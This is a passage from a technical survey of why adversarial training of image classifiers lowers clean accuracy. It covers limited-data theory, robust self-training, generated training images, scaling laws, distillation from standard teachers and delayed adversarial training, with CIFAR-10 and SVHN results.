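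The law also concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness, whereas the usual benchmarks measure robust accuracy on new images, mostly under ℓ∞ attacks. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to models with several outputs, less concentrated data and examples that depend on one another, but still requires noisy labels. Size alone is also not enough for robustness, since Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of model stayed non-robust however large it became.

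### How far robustness moves the best boundary

Morris and colleagues, whose bound allows any classifier, study two classes that meet at the Bayes classifier's boundary, with no gap between them. Their result covers the case the distance argument leaves out, where some robust error is unavoidable.

They measure the most robust classifier's geometric accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the region of the input space it assigns to class 1 and the region the Bayes classifier assigns to class 1. This is the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other, and a smaller distance means better geometric accuracy. Within any bounded part of the space, the distance is at most of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth and at most of order √ε if it has corners.

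Corners matter because attacks succeed in a strip along the boundary, and cutting off a corner makes the boundary shorter. In two dimensions, cutting to a depth r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers robust error by about εr. The cut also gives the wrong label to an area of about r², where one class is more likely than the other by only about r, so it adds about r³ to the error. The cut therefore lowers robust error overall until r reaches about √ε. At ε = 0.01 that is a depth of order 0.1, while a smooth boundary would move by only about 0.01.

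Geometric accuracy can differ greatly from test accuracy. A classifier that mislabels one tiny patch far from the boundary loses almost no test accuracy, but its Hausdorff distance is large. If a boundary instead moves by h everywhere, the mislabelled strip has width h and the two classes are almost equally likely inside it, so clean accuracy falls by only about h². The theorem therefore suggests a very small loss of clean accuracy when ε is small enough.

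The usual budgets are probably not small enough. In the smooth case, the constant in front of ε grows in proportion to the dimension. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, ε times the dimension is about 96, while each colour value ranges only from 0 to 1. Unless the other factors in the constant are tiny, the bound does not restrict where the decision boundary can be.

### How many examples it would take

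Morris and colleagues extend their result to a classifier fitted to a finite sample, but the number of examples the result requires grows exponentially with the dimension d, up to about ε^(−3d). With ε = 0.1, that is a million examples in two dimensions and 10³⁰ in ten. They think the true requirement may be closer to ε^(−d), enough to place an example within ε of every point, which would still be ten billion in ten dimensions.

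Prach and Lampert prove a similar guarantee for separated classes. If some classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of size δ to d-dimensional inputs, then 37 × (1/δ)^d examples, with 1/δ rounded up, are enough for nearest-neighbour classification to reach 99% robust accuracy against changes of size δ/2. If CIFAR-10's classes were as far apart as its training images, δ would be 0.106 and the guarantee would require 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. Far fewer may be enough for real images, but the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that one can be found with a realistic dataset.

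In some tasks no method can do much better. Prach and Lampert use a task like Nakkiran's, with 16 large features of ±1 and one tiny feature that reveals the label. The large features have 65,536 combinations, and an arbitrary rule links them to the label. A thousand training examples cover at most 1.5% of the combinations, and a robust classifier can do no better than chance on the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy is at most 50.8%, although a classifier that uses the tiny feature can reach 100% clean accuracy.

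They also tested whether model capacity or data was the limit on CIFAR-10, using networks whose structure guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input. These networks could fit the training images robustly, almost perfectly in one case, but did much worse on test images. One architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function. When trained with a different loss function, it was provably robust on 61.7% of test images against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255. Each doubling of the training set raised provable robustness by about five points, so the number of examples limited these networks more than their capacity did.

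## Raghunathan et al.: how limited training data can create the trade-off

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that too little training data can explain the loss of clean accuracy. They show that training on perturbed examples can raise clean error even when every added example is correctly labeled and the model class contains a perfectly accurate and robust predictor. In such cases, the cause cannot be a conflict in the data or a model that is too simple.

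Their proof uses linear regression, where the model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Clean error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct value on new, unmodified inputs. The correct values contain no noise.

### A correct example that raises clean error

A large network has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. The training procedure affects which one the network ends up with. Raghunathan and colleagues study a simple version of this, minimum-norm regression, which picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit every example exactly. Gradient descent finds the same solution if it starts with all weights at zero.

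Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), so its correct value is 1. This example determines the third weight but not the first two, which stay at zero. If we add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 1, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is (0.5, 0.5).

The first weight has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. The net effect on clean error depends on how much each feature varies in new inputs. If the features vary independently around zero, each weight adds to the clean error its squared distance from its true value, multiplied by the variance of its feature.

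| Training data | First two weights | Clean error, variances 1 and 10 | Clean error, variances 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) only | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| With (1, 1, 0) added | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

The same calculation works for any true weights a and b and any variances λ₁ and λ₂. Without the added example, the clean error is λ₁a² + λ₂b². With it, both weights become (a + b)/2, so each is wrong by half the difference between a and b, and the clean error is (λ₁ + λ₂)(a − b)²/4. Comparing the two and factorising shows that the added example raises clean error when

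λ₂(a + b)(a − 3b) > λ₁(a + b)(3a − b)

Raghunathan and colleagues leave the factor (a + b) out of this inequality, so their version is correct only if a + b is positive. For true weights of 1 and 0, the inequality reduces to λ₂ > 3λ₁, so the added example does harm if the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's.

### The benefit and cost of added data

Theorem 1 extends this to any number of features and examples. It splits the true weights that the original data leave undetermined into two perpendicular parts. The added data reveal one part, v, and neither dataset reveals the other, w. With Σ for the covariance of the inputs, the theorem is:

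clean error without the added data − clean error with it = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The second term can be negative, and added data raise clean error when it outweighs the first. In the example, the undetermined weights (1, 0) split into v = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.5, −0.5). With variances of 1 and 10, the first term is 2.75 and the second is −4.5, so clean error rises by 1.75. The original model lacked both v and w, but the errors this caused in the second weight cancelled out. The added example supplies only v, so the error from lacking w remains.

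Raghunathan and colleagues derive three conditions under which added data cannot raise clean error:

- The inputs vary equally in every direction. Perpendicular errors then cannot interact, so the second term is zero.
- The original and added data together cover every direction, which leaves no w.
- There is one added example, and the part of it that the original data do not cover lies along a principal direction of the inputs' variation (an eigenvector of Σ).

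Raghunathan et al. also show that clean error can increase greatly only if the true weights have a considerably larger sum of squares than the weights from standard training. The harm therefore occurs when the correct function is more complex than a simple one that already fits most of the data.

### Local and global fit

A second example shows the same effect with curves. The correct function is a staircase that rounds each input down to a whole number, so 4 and 4.5 both map to 4. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the perturbations are the points halfway to the next step. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and training picks the spline that bends least while fitting the data.

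Training on the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from a staircase of ten steps produces a straight line. The line is correct at every whole number, including the five not used in training, and wrong only at the rare halfway points. Adding the halfway point 4.5, with its correct value of 4, makes the curve flatten there, then continue in the wrong direction and miss the higher steps. Adding another whole number instead would leave the line unchanged.

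Fitting a spline is linear regression on transformed inputs, so Theorem 1 applies. The spline's overall shape corresponds to directions with large variance, like the second feature in the example above, and local wiggles correspond to directions with small variance. Learning a local detail can therefore disturb the overall shape, where mistakes add more to the error. Raghunathan and colleagues construct a family of staircases in which the ratio of the two clean errors grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

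More data removes the harm, because a training set that includes every step leaves little to extrapolate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) simulated a noisy version of the staircase in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. Robust training had higher clean error than standard training on small samples, but the gap closed as the sample grew, and robust training eventually had the lower error. When they made the staircase flat, robust training was better at every sample size, because the correct function was simple and the perturbed examples helped to average out the noise.

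### The gap on CIFAR-10 as labelled data grow

To see whether neural networks behave the same way, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-2 on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images up to all 50,000. The gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. With the full training set, standard training reached 94.63%, while adversarial training reached 94.15% with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and 92.69% with a budget of 2/255.

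They conclude that the gap could disappear with unlimited data. This is an extrapolation, since a gap of almost two points remained at 2/255 when they used every available image. Each result is also an average of only two runs.

Tsipras and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with adversarial training helping slightly on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and hurting on large ones. The experiments differ in several ways:

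| | Raghunathan and colleagues | Tsipras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-40-2 | Small ResNet |
| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |
| ℓ∞ budgets with the full training set | 1/255 and 2/255 | 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 |
| Training batches | Half clean, half adversarial | Adversarial only |

Tsipras and colleagues also trained on half-clean batches with the full dataset. At 2/255, their network lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy, close to the WideResNet's loss of 1.9. The two groups' results therefore differ on small subsets but not much on the full dataset. The network or the mix of clean and adversarial examples could explain the difference on small subsets.

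Raghunathan and colleagues also got different results from Tsipras and colleagues on MNIST. In Raghunathan and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the adversarially trained network had lower clean error than the standard one on small subsets, and the two reached the same low error as the data grew. They attribute the difference to a different initialisation, which made training work better. If so, at least some of the loss of clean accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues saw came from the training procedure rather than the data.

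### Robust accuracy needs more examples than clean accuracy

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* studies a related question, how many training examples robust accuracy requires, using two normally distributed classes with opposite centres. A simple way to learn to distinguish the classes is to multiply each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and use the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier.

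Suppose there are 10,000 features, the centre of class +1 has the value 1 in every feature, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the approximate accuracies are:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The noise in the weights barely affects clean inputs, because it mostly cancels out over many features. But the attacker can lower the score by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, in which the noise adds up. With one training example, that sum is about four times as large as it would be without noise.

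When the noise is as large as the theorem allows, this method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d for d features. No other method can do much better, since every method has a robust error close to one half with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. The proof shows that so few examples leave too much uncertainty about the centres, and an attacker can make the two classes look alike by applying the same shift to every example in a class.

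The same study found this pattern on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

These results explain low robust accuracy but not the loss of clean accuracy, since the same weights in the table eventually do well on both clean and attacked inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues' theorem shows that a shortage of data can lower clean accuracy too. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that most of the extra examples need no labels, because checking whether a prediction stays the same under attack does not require the correct label.

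### When more data do not close the gap

Raghunathan and colleagues assume that perturbations are consistent, meaning that they don't change the correct answer. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, also consider attacks strong enough to change it. They study two normally distributed classes centred at μ and −μ, using a linear loss, −y·w·x, and a limit on the size of the weight w.

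If the attacker's budget is at least μ, the clean loss eventually rises with every additional training example. An attacker with this budget can move the centre of each class to the midpoint or beyond, which makes the feature useless under attack. With few examples, the feature may look stronger than it is, so the model uses it and does well on clean inputs. As the sample grows, it becomes clear that the feature is not robust, and the model stops using it.

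Min and colleagues prove that more data always lower the clean loss for budgets well below μ. For budgets just below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again according to their theorem, but this part depends on a mistake in the formula for the robust weight. Suppose the average of y·x in the training data is 0.5, the budget is 0.8 and w can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst-case score is 0.5w − 0.8|w|, which is highest at w = 0. The formula instead gives w = −1, where the score is −1.3. With the correct weight, the clean loss falls steadily for every budget below μ, and the result for strong attackers still holds. The rise in the middle has some separate support, because it also appears in their simulations that count classification errors instead of using the linear loss.

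*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies the gap between the clean losses of robust and standard models on the same distribution. When the budget is below μ, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. When the budget is above μ, the gap keeps growing towards a positive limit. The same mistake doubles that limit but changes neither pattern.

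This makes both CIFAR-10 curves harder to interpret. A gap that grows as the training set increases to 50,000 images, as Tsipras and colleagues found, could still disappear with more data, and a gap that shrinks could level off above zero.

The effect of more data also depends on which examples are added. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then removed the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest before adversarial training:

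| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Including the hardest images thus moves the model along the trade-off, raising clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowering robust accuracy by 1.6. Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can only memorise these images. In one test, a network trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while a network trained without them scored 0% on them. The low score is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose images that networks get wrong.

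In another of their experiments, training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy with standard training but 19.92% with adversarial training. With the 10,000 easiest images, the figures were 78.46% and 61.63%. The two sets are the same size and almost equally useful for standard training, so how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses depends on more than the number of labelled examples.

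Lee and colleagues also tried keeping the hard images but training the network to be less certain of their labels. This raised robust accuracy about as much as removing the images did, and it lowered clean accuracy less.

### From linear regression to deep networks

The linear example adds one chosen training point, whereas adversarial training keeps searching for perturbations that change the model's output. After the model learns the weights (0.5, 0.5, 1), an attacker could change the second feature alone. This would change the prediction but not the correct value, so training would add that point too and lower the second weight to zero. If training added enough consistent perturbations to cover every direction that leaves the correct value unchanged, the model would recover the true weights exactly.

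The splines are better evidence, because the harm remains even when training adds every point within the budget on one side of each example. Raghunathan and colleagues also construct an example in which training minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares, so the effect does not depend on one rule. But nobody knows exactly which rule describes deep network training, so the theorem cannot predict how much clean accuracy a given network will lose.

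The linear model also fails to reproduce how the loss of clean accuracy grows with the budget. In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the loss roughly doubled with each doubling of the budget. In the linear model, moving the training example (0, 0, 1) only 1% of the way to (1, 1, 0) gives (0.01, 0.01, 0.99), which still has the correct value 1. Fitting this point exactly gives the same weights, (0.5, 0.5, 1), as fitting (1, 1, 0), and therefore the same clean error. A full explanation would have to account for this difference, perhaps by including noise or models that do not fit every example exactly.

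The 2019 study by Raghunathan and colleagues gives more direct evidence that real networks lose accuracy in generalising from the training set. Standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 both reached 100% clean accuracy on the training images, and adversarial training also reached 100% robust accuracy on them. On test images, clean accuracy was 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The network that Yang and colleagues trained also fitted its training images robustly but generalised less well. This pattern fits the explanation from limited data, but it does not rule out a conflict in the underlying distribution, because a network can memorise its training images whether or not that conflict exists.

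Raghunathan and colleagues varied the amount of training data only at budgets of 2/255 or less, because the WideResNet-40-2 was too small to fit adversarial examples at 8/255. The loss of clean accuracy is largest at 8/255, and they did not test whether the gap there also shrinks as labelled data grow.

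## Teaching a robust model with a standard model's predictions

In the linear example of Raghunathan and colleagues, fitting a perturbed input raised clean error because minimum-norm regression penalizes all weights equally, even though errors in some weights matter more on new inputs. How much each weight matters depends on how the inputs vary, which can be measured without labels. Robust self-training (RST) uses unlabeled inputs to keep a robust model's predictions close to a standard model's. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed RST in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) to raise robust accuracy, and Raghunathan and colleagues later examined its effect on clean accuracy.

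### The steps and the loss

1. Train a standard model on the labelled images.
2. Let this model label a large set of extra images. Its answers are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a robust model on the original and the newly labelled images, using clean and attacked versions of both.

The standard model contributes only its predictions to the robust model's training. In a two-phase schedule, the robust model would instead start from the standard model's weights.

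The loss in the third step is the sum of four parts, with weights α, β, γ and λ. Here f is the robust model, ỹ is the pseudo-label of an extra image x̃, and a prime marks an attacked image:

| | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | α · average of L(f(x), y) | β · average of max L(f(x′), y) |
| Extra | γ · average of L(f(x̃), ỹ) | λ · average of max L(f(x̃′), ỹ) |

When Raghunathan and colleagues combined RST with PGD training on all of CIFAR-10, they weighted the four loss terms 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45. The last two terms were for the extra images, which therefore received nine tenths of the total weight. RST also works with TRADES, whose KL term then replaces the losses on attacked images.

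### Why RST cannot raise clean error in linear regression

Raghunathan and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, for linear regression without noise, with consistent perturbations and unlimited unlabelled inputs, the RST model has clean error no higher than the standard model's and robust error equal to its own clean error.

The RST model must fit every labelled example exactly, and its prediction must stay the same under every allowed perturbation of every input. Many settings of the weights usually satisfy both requirements. RST picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs have the smallest average squared difference from the standard model's, (θ − θ_std)ᵀΣ(θ − θ_std). The covariance Σ also determines how much each direction contributes to clean error, so RST stays closest to the standard model in the directions that contribute most.

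In the earlier example, the true weights are (1, 0, 1), the labelled example is (0, 0, 1), its perturbed version is (1, 1, 0), and the first two features have variances of 1 and 10. The standard model's weights are (0, 0, 1). Under RST, the third weight must be 1 and the first two must sum to 1. RST chooses the weights that minimise θ₁² + 10θ₂² under these constraints, so θ₁ = 10/11 and θ₂ = 1/11.

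| Training | First two weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Minimum-norm, with the perturbed example | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 |
| RST | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.09 |

The standard model's prediction falls from 1 to 0 when the attacker replaces (0, 0, 1) with (1, 1, 0). The RST model predicts 1 for both inputs.

The general proof applies Pythagoras' theorem. RST moves from the standard weights to the nearest point in the flat set of weights that satisfy both requirements, and this set contains the true weights. When distance is measured using Σ, the shortest path meets the set at a right angle. The standard model's clean error therefore equals the squared length of the move plus the RST model's clean error, which in the example is 1 = 0.91 + 0.09. The guarantee would fail if a perturbation could change the correct answer, because the true weights would then lie outside the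 set. The proof also does not cover neural networks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh category for everything else, then kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same 500,000 images. Their results are for a WideResNet-28-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

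| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| RST with PGD training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| RST with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The paper describes the attack as 20 steps of PGD in one place and as 40 steps with five restarts in another. The PGD training row matches the published accuracies of Mądry and colleagues' network, so differences in architecture or training recipe may explain some of RST's lead.

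RST raises both accuracies considerably, but it does not remove the trade-off at this budget. For a fair comparison, the standard model should also be trained with the extra images, and standard self-training with them reaches 96.4%. RST with PGD training is 4.6 points below that, and RST with TRADES is 6.7 points below. Without extra images, the gaps are 7.9 and 11.2 points, so RST removes roughly 40% of the gap in each case.

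Robust consistency training uses the same extra images but no pseudo-labels. It only penalises predictions that change under attack, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower than that of TRADES trained without extra images. The gain in clean accuracy therefore depends on the pseudo-labels.

At smaller budgets RST even beats standard training. These results are for a WideResNet-40-2, averaged over two runs, and the standard model has 94.63% clean accuracy:

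| ℓ∞ budget | PGD training, clean / robust | RST with PGD training, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.15% / 85.59% | 95.58% / 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 92.69% / 77.87% | 95.15% / 83.50% |

The standard model in this comparison had no extra images. In the table above, extra images raised standard accuracy by 1.2 points on the larger network. A similar gain here would cancel RST's lead of 0.95 points at 1/255 and 0.52 at 2/255. The results still show that training with unlabelled images can make a model robust to small perturbations without reducing its accuracy below that of ordinary training on the labelled set.

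RST helped most when labels were scarce, as the limited-data explanation predicts. It raised robust accuracy over adversarial training by about 15 points on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and by about 5 points on larger ones. The experiments on small subsets used slightly more label information than the subset sizes suggest, because the classifier that selected the extra images had been trained on CIFAR-10's labels.

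Raghunathan and colleagues also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image. Standard training gave 94.6% clean and 0.2% robust accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 95.0% and 73.9%, so it did not reduce clean accuracy. Adding RST raised both figures further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

### Are the images or the labels responsible?

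Carmon and colleagues separated the two effects on SVHN, which has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones with known labels. At a budget of 4/255, adversarial training on the core set gave 94.7% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images without their labels and training with RST gave 97.1% and 86.0%. Restoring the true labels gave 97.5% and 86.4%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from having more images, and the standard model's predictions worked almost as well as true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, a concurrent study from 2019, found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

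Carmon and colleagues explain why imperfect labels suffice, using the two normally distributed classes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The classifier's weights are an average over the labelled examples, so if a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, they cancel half of the correct ones, leaving a third of the signal. The average still points in the right direction, and more examples reduce the noise. The number of unlabelled examples in their guarantee grows at the same rate as the number of labelled examples in ordinary robust training, but the constant is 72 times as large.

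Irrelevant images are more of a problem. If only half of the extra inputs belong to the task, then by the same analysis training needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many in total. This limits how much a search for similar photographs can help. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but using a million gave no further gain, because lower-ranked images are less likely to show a CIFAR-10 class.

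### Generated images

Image generators avoid this shortage. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through repeated denoising. They asked it for images of a given class and used that class as the label, so they needed no pseudo-labels. For the smallest dataset they generated five million images and let a standard classifier choose the best fifth. They then trained with TRADES at 8/255. The first row below is an earlier result with an older generator:

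| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million, older generator | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

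With the better generator, a hundredth of the images gave the same robustness and 3.6 points more clean accuracy. The runs with more images also trained for longer, so the table does not isolate the effect of quantity.

The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so its output can't contain information about cats or ships beyond what was in those images or in the generator's design. Some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses at 8/255 can therefore be recovered from the original data, though the usual procedure doesn't recover it. This fits the linear theory, in which the harm comes from a training rule that poorly matches how the inputs vary. It also means that how much data is "too little" depends partly on the training method.

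### Scaling laws and images that change class

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the TRADES loss on attacked test images with a formula of this form:

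L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. Poorer images raise both B and E. When the images are good, the most efficient use of extra computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' largest network, with 267 million parameters, was too big for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, had 93.11% accuracy on clean images and 71.59% under AutoAttack. It was 0.9 points more accurate than the larger network under AutoAttack and 0.14 points less accurate on clean images.

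Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best model. Their fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited images of perfect quality, and they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. That estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, and a better architecture or training method would change the curves.

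They also examined the attacked images to look for a reason for the limit. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had succeeded against the best model. On average, the people were about 25 points less accurate on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

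If these judgements are right, some perturbations of 8/255 are not consistent, contrary to what Raghunathan and colleagues assume. The images that seem to show another class matter most for clean accuracy, because a robust classifier must give them their original label even though they look like clean images of something else. They make up about 3% of the test set. This estimate is rough, since the three raters came from the research team and the attacks targeted a single network, but it suggests that a conflict in the data could account for part of the accuracy lost at this budget.

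A diffusion model's internal features can also help. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added a loss term that pushes a classifier's features for an attacked image toward the diffusion model's features for the original. For a WideResNet-34-10 trained without generated images, clean accuracy rose from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The gains were smaller for a vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images, where clean accuracy rose from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%.

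When Huang and colleagues instead took the features from a network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy in one setting fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, lower than without any teacher.

### Standard models as teachers on the same images

RST combines a standard model's predictions with extra images, so results from RST cannot show whether the predictions help by themselves. Knowledge distillation tests this more directly, because a student network learns from a teacher's full set of probabilities, such as 70% cat and 25% dog, on the ordinary training images.

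Researchers disagreed about whether a standard model makes a good teacher for a robust student. The methods LBGAT and LTD use one, whereas the researchers behind ARD, IAD and RSLAD found that it did harm and used a large robust teacher instead. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, suggest that the student's size explains the disagreement. They ran all five methods with a standard teacher on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD:

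| Method | WideResNet-34-10 student | ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 86.84% / 56.83% | 83.92% / 51.71% |
| ARD | 88.84% / 58.22% | 80.11% / 48.60% |
| IAD | 87.65% / 60.65% | 79.82% / 49.71% |
| RSLAD | 87.91% / 60.46% | 86.93% / 46.00% |
| LTD | 84.42% / 58.80% | 80.85% / 50.80% |
| LBGAT | 88.70% / 59.64% | 77.85% / 45.80% |

The standard teacher made every large student more robust and every small one less robust. Clean accuracy mostly followed the same pattern, except that it fell in the large network with LTD and rose in the small one with RSLAD. This evidence is only suggestive, because in another comparison Zhou and Pei list LBGAT on a ResNet-18 at 49.57% under PGD, almost 4 points higher than in this one.

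They also offer a reason why a robust model would need such a teacher. Suppose each class has two distinguishing features, such as a car's wheels and its windows, and that 60% of images show both, 20% only the first and 20% only the second. A standard model that has learned the first feature still benefits from learning the second, because otherwise it misclassifies the images that show only the second. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature is easy to attack at first. In one of their numerical examples, learning the second feature raises the probability of the correct class under attack from 0 to 0.20 on images that show only that feature, but lowers it from 0.52 to 0.21 on images that show both. The average gets worse, so adversarial training does not favor learning the second feature, and clean accuracy is lower on images that show only that feature. The conclusion depends on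 the assumed numbers. If the new feature were only as vulnerable as the old one, learning it would help both groups.

Zhou and Pei's own method, CKTAT, makes the standard teacher easier to follow. Its loss is:

KL(T^τ(x) ‖ S(x′)) + β · KL(S(x) ‖ S(x′))

T is the standard teacher and S is the robust student. The first term compares the student's prediction on the attacked image with the teacher's prediction on the clean one, and the second resembles the robustness term in TRADES. The temperature τ softens the teacher's probabilities, so a 99% probability for "cat" might become 70%. The student starts from the teacher's weights.

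With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CKTAT had 83.45% clean accuracy and 51.87% accuracy under AutoAttack at β = 6, and 86.54% and 50.01% at β = 0. The same paper's TRADES network had 82.40% and 48.72%. Pang and colleagues' squared-error version of TRADES, with the same architecture, is 0.3 points more accurate on clean images than CKTAT at β = 6 but 2.3 points less robust. All of these clean accuracies are well below the 93.02% that *VanillaBench* gives for a standard ResNet-18.

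The teacher's predictions helped only when softened. At β = 6, CKTAT without the teacher term had 82.20% clean accuracy and 55.34% accuracy under PGD. Adding the teacher's unsoftened predictions lowered these to 81.64% and 53.40%, while adding predictions softened with a temperature of 5 raised them to 83.45% and 56.81%. The copied weights contributed almost as much as the softened predictions, since removing them reduced the accuracies to 82.50% and 55.72%.

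## Switching from clean to adversarial examples during training

A robust network can benefit from standard training even without a teacher or extra images. In a two-phase schedule, the network trains on clean examples until a chosen switching epoch, then on adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues tried delaying adversarial training on ImageNet, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. Gupta and colleagues later developed the idea into Delayed Adversarial Training, mainly to save computing time.

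### What early adversarial examples contribute

PGD always attacks the current network, which changes a great deal during training, so an image that fools the network at epoch 10 may not fool the final one.

Gupta and colleagues checked this with a WideResNet-28x10 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. They attacked the test images using the network's weights from earlier epochs, then gave the resulting images to the finished network. It classified images from the early attacks almost as accurately as clean ones. The attacks became much more effective at the first drop in the learning rate, after epoch 100. A ResNet-50 behaved similarly. They conclude that adversarial examples from the early epochs do little for robustness, although each one takes ten PGD steps to compute.

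That conclusion doesn't quite follow, since the finished network may resist the early attacks because it trained on them. Robust networks also tend to resist attacks computed on less robust ones. When Gupta and colleagues attacked a separate, normally trained WideResNet and tested their robust network on the resulting images, it classified 86.7% of them correctly, 1.2 points below its clean accuracy. A better test is to leave the early adversarial examples out of training and see what changes.

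### The algorithm and the switching rule

In the basic algorithm, the user picks the switching epoch S in advance. The network trains on clean batches up to epoch S. After that, PGD replaces every image in each batch with an attacked version, and training continues from the same weights. With S = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training.

A second version of the algorithm sets S automatically. After each epoch, it compares the clean training loss with the average over the previous W epochs and switches to adversarial examples once the two are within D% of each other. Suppose W is 5, D is 5 and the average is 0.20. A loss of 0.17 is 15% below the average, so clean training continues. A loss of 0.195 is 2.5% below, so training switches to adversarial examples in the next epoch.

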